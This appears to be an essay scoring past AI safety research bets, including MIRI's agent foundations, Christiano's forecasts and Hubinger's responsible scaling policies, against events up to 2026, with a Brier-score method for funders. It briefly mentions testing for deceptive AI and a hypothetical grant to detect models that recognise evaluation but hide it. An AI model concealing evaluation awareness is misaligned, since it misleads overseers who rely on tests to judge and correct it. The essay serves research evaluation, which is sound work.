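In October 2023, Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023) described seven steps by which responsible scaling policies (RSPs) could make AI safe. In this scenario, companies promise to stop at certain capabilities, governments make the promises binding, and researchers learn to understand models well enough to show that they are safe. Any company that can't show this for its models then has to wait.

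The oldest bet in the table is MIRI's 2014 agent foundations programme, a set of mathematical problems about how an ideal reasoner should make decisions.

| Made | Claim | What had happened by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Theory of ideal reasoners will help make advanced AI safe (MIRI) | MIRI moved its main effort elsewhere in 2024 | Unsuccessful so far |
| Before 2023 | Debate and decomposition will work on small GPT-3 models (Christiano) | They needed models about 100 times larger | Wrong about scale |
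| 2021 | Developers facing dangerous AI would use human feedback (Christiano) | OpenAI used it in ChatGPT a year later, and others followed | Right about use |
| 2021 | Ideas from debate and amplification will help people use AI to judge AI | AI feedback is common, but debate is not a standard method | Partly right |
| 2021 | Work on robustness will make developers train more carefully against attacks | They do, but its influence is hard to trace | Unsettled |
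| 2021 | Warnings about deceptive AI will help people notice signs of it and pause | Developers test for it, but most of the 2026 pauses followed other incidents | Partly right |
| 2021 | A modest chance that interpretability finds a serious fault and changes a developer's course | No public case | Unsettled |
| 2023 | More companies will adopt RSPs (Hubinger) | Twelve had frameworks by early 2026 | Right |
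| 2023 | Governments will turn RSPs into hard regulation | Some laws require a framework but not a pause | Partly right |
| 2023 | Companies will stop at thresholds until they can show safety | Anthropic dropped its promise, and OpenAI paused some work on Astra | Mostly wrong |

Christiano's list holds up fairly well, but the test was easy because he was describing tools people would use in an emergency, and the sudden jump never came. He also wrote that governance and the make-up of safety teams would probably matter a lot but be harder to trace to safety research. That fits the record of chip controls and government testing.

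His mistake about debate is more informative because he had specified a scale. Someone can be right about a method but start work on it several years too early. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold error in the scale means waiting ln 100 / ln 4 = 3.3 years, or longer if larger models also need more training text.

Hubinger said he didn't expect his story to come true by default, and that it could fail at any step. Even if each of the seven steps had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole story would have only a 21% chance, so the failure of the later steps doesn't show that he was a poor forecaster. But the title of his post, *RSPs are pauses done right*, made a stronger claim, which two readers later reconsidered in the comments. One thought the claim was wrong for voluntary policies but could be roughly right if international regulation enforced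 them. The other returned to the post after hearing Holden Karnofsky say in an interview that a unilateral pause had never been the intention. This reader thought Hubinger had confused voluntary promises with regulation, and that the world had got mainly the promises.

One of Hubinger's technical claims has held up less well. He wrote that developers could test capabilities reliably with fine-tuning and careful engineering. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, objected that people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model. Hubinger conceded that he had probably put it too strongly, but replied that such gains were usually small. His example was having a model write out its reasoning, which at the time did little for most tasks. Less than a year later OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which did far better than earlier models at mathematics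 and coding.

MIRI has been unusually blunt about its own work. In 2020 it said that a largely secret line of research, begun in 2017 and separate from its agent foundations work, had mostly failed. In early 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and it prioritised policy and public communication instead. The agent foundations team left later that year. Agent foundations research did produce mathematics that specialists admire, including a 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved statements, but no developer is known to have used it to make a model safer. MIRI's judgement rests partly on its belief that dangerous AI will come soon, so the theory could still be useful if there is more time than MIRI expects.

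None of these claims came with a numerical probability, so the Brier rule can't score them. Muehlhauser (2019) ran into the same problem in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, where many of the forecasts made at least ten years ahead were too vague to judge. Conditional claims are also hard to test. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* estimates that very good RSPs could cut the risk from AI about tenfold, but no company has adopted policies that most critics would call very good, so nothing that has happened so far can refute the estimate.

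### What distorts the scores

People remember successes better than similar attempts that achieved less. Christiano's circle was as hopeful about debate and amplification as about RLHF, but those two have had much less effect, so RLHF alone is a poor guide to how often a few safety researchers with a working demonstration can change an industry. Sempere's review avoids this selection bias by covering nearly every grant in two rounds, whereas the LessWrong vote and Richardson's examples start from work people already admire.

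Knowing the result also changes how likely it seems to have been. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Readers who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won said the chance had been 57%. In a related study, he and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they had.

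Because of this, a claim made in 2026 that "everyone could see that RLHF would matter" is almost worthless, and a claim that "that video game was obviously a waste" is not much better. Oliver Habryka was right to warn that he might be misremembering what colleagues had told him about RLHF before ChatGPT. Hindsight also affects estimates of the counterfactual, because once a method has succeeded, it is easy to imagine that somebody else would have found it soon.

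Much of this record comes from people assessing their own work. Hubinger helped draft the policy he was defending, and Open Philanthropy's staff scored their own forecasts. Such assessments aren't always flattering, as those by MIRI and Christiano show, but people judging themselves can choose which old claims to bring up. Outsiders such as Sempere have less to gain but also have less information.

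A project's score also depends on when it is assessed. In early 2018, RLHF was a way to train simulated robots and Atari players, with little sign of commercial value. In 2020 it was a good way to train models to write summaries, and by 2023 it was used to train ChatGPT, a major commercial success. Assessments of interpretability and debate could still change in the same way. It is too early to call them failures, but if we always postponed judgment on disappointing projects, we could never count any as a failure.

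### Four lessons and their exceptions

Safety work seems to spread when it also makes products better. RLHF made models more helpful, and probes made filters against misuse cheaper. Anthropic's first filters against biological weapons are an exception, which the company built largely because of its own policy, despite the cost and the lack of customer demand. Commercial value is a fair guide to how fast something will spread, but the work that most needs a funder may be the kind that no customer wants, because companies are least likely to do it by themselves.

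The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and political moods develop separately, and that policy changes when they briefly come together. Advocates can use these moments if they have a proposal ready. RAND's compute threshold fits this account well, because Jason Matheny had given Congress a figure four months before the White House needed one. But Yonadav Shavit's plan for verifying training runs was also ready in 2023, in more detail, and no major AI law includes it. The plan required new chip features and cooperation between governments, while a threshold required only one line of text. Having a proposal ready helps most when officials can use it with almost no changes.

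Several cases suggest that people inside institutions matter more than papers. Matheny, Jade Leung and Christiano all took ideas into government, and the paper that made the fullest case for regulating compute came out after the first rules. OpenAI's board is an exception. In November 2023 its members, who included Helen Toner of CSET, dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back and Toner had lost her seat. The board had less power than its formal position suggested, because the staff and investors could go elsewhere. Papers can also have an effect without their authors' involvement, as when Huawei and others built models of GPT-3's size after reading OpenAI's description of it.

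Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause suggests that companies keep commitments only while they can meet them. OpenAI's decision on Astra is a partial exception. The company lacked the required controls for some of the work, and it stopped that work without rewriting the rule. But it had to wait only weeks, while Anthropic feared a delay of years. Some companies also miss commitments that aren't hard to meet. At least four of the 16 that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had not done so by early 2026.

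These lessons came from the cases that seem to support them, so those cases can't confirm them. A funder could test the lessons by using them to forecast the results of new projects.

### How to record a bet in advance

Suppose a funder is considering a $200,000 grant to a team that wants to build a test for detecting models that recognise when they are being evaluated but hide it. Before making the grant, the funder could write down the following.

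| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind publicly states that a test of this kind led it to change a model's training, safeguards or release date |
| Deadline | 31 December 2028 |
| Probability with the grant | 30% |
| Probability without it | 20% |
| Expected date without it | Mid-2030 |
| Evidence against the bet | Developers publish results from the test but report no changed decision, or another team releases an equally good test first |
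| Judge | A named person with no stake in the grant |

The outcome includes any test of this kind, not just the team's, so it could also happen without the grant. By these figures, the grant raises the chance of a changed decision by ten percentage points, which works out to $2 million per expected change. The funder can then judge whether that is worth the money, and a critic can dispute specific figures.

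If the outcome happens by the deadline, the 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it doesn't, the forecast scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. A funder who really believes in a 30% chance should expect a score of

0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

Claiming 60% to make the project look better would raise the expected score to 0.30, and claiming 10% to seem cautious would raise it to 0.25. Lower scores are better, so forecasters get the best expected score by writing down what they believe.

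We can learn very little from a single score, and even a good average can mislead. If 30% of a funder's bets succeed, giving every bet a 30% chance scores 0.21. That beats the 0.25 from giving every bet a 50% chance, even though it doesn't separate good projects from bad ones. Open Philanthropy could use 0.25 as its benchmark because about half of its scored events happened. Funders of speculative research should compare their scores with what they would get by always predicting their usual success rate.

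The 20% is harder to check, because it is a counterfactual. The funder could record the same kind of forecast for applications it turns down and follow those projects too. If they succeed nearly as often as the funded ones, the grants are probably adding little. But rejected projects tend to be weaker, which would make the grants look better than they are. A fairer test would be to choose at random among applications the funder thinks are about equally good.
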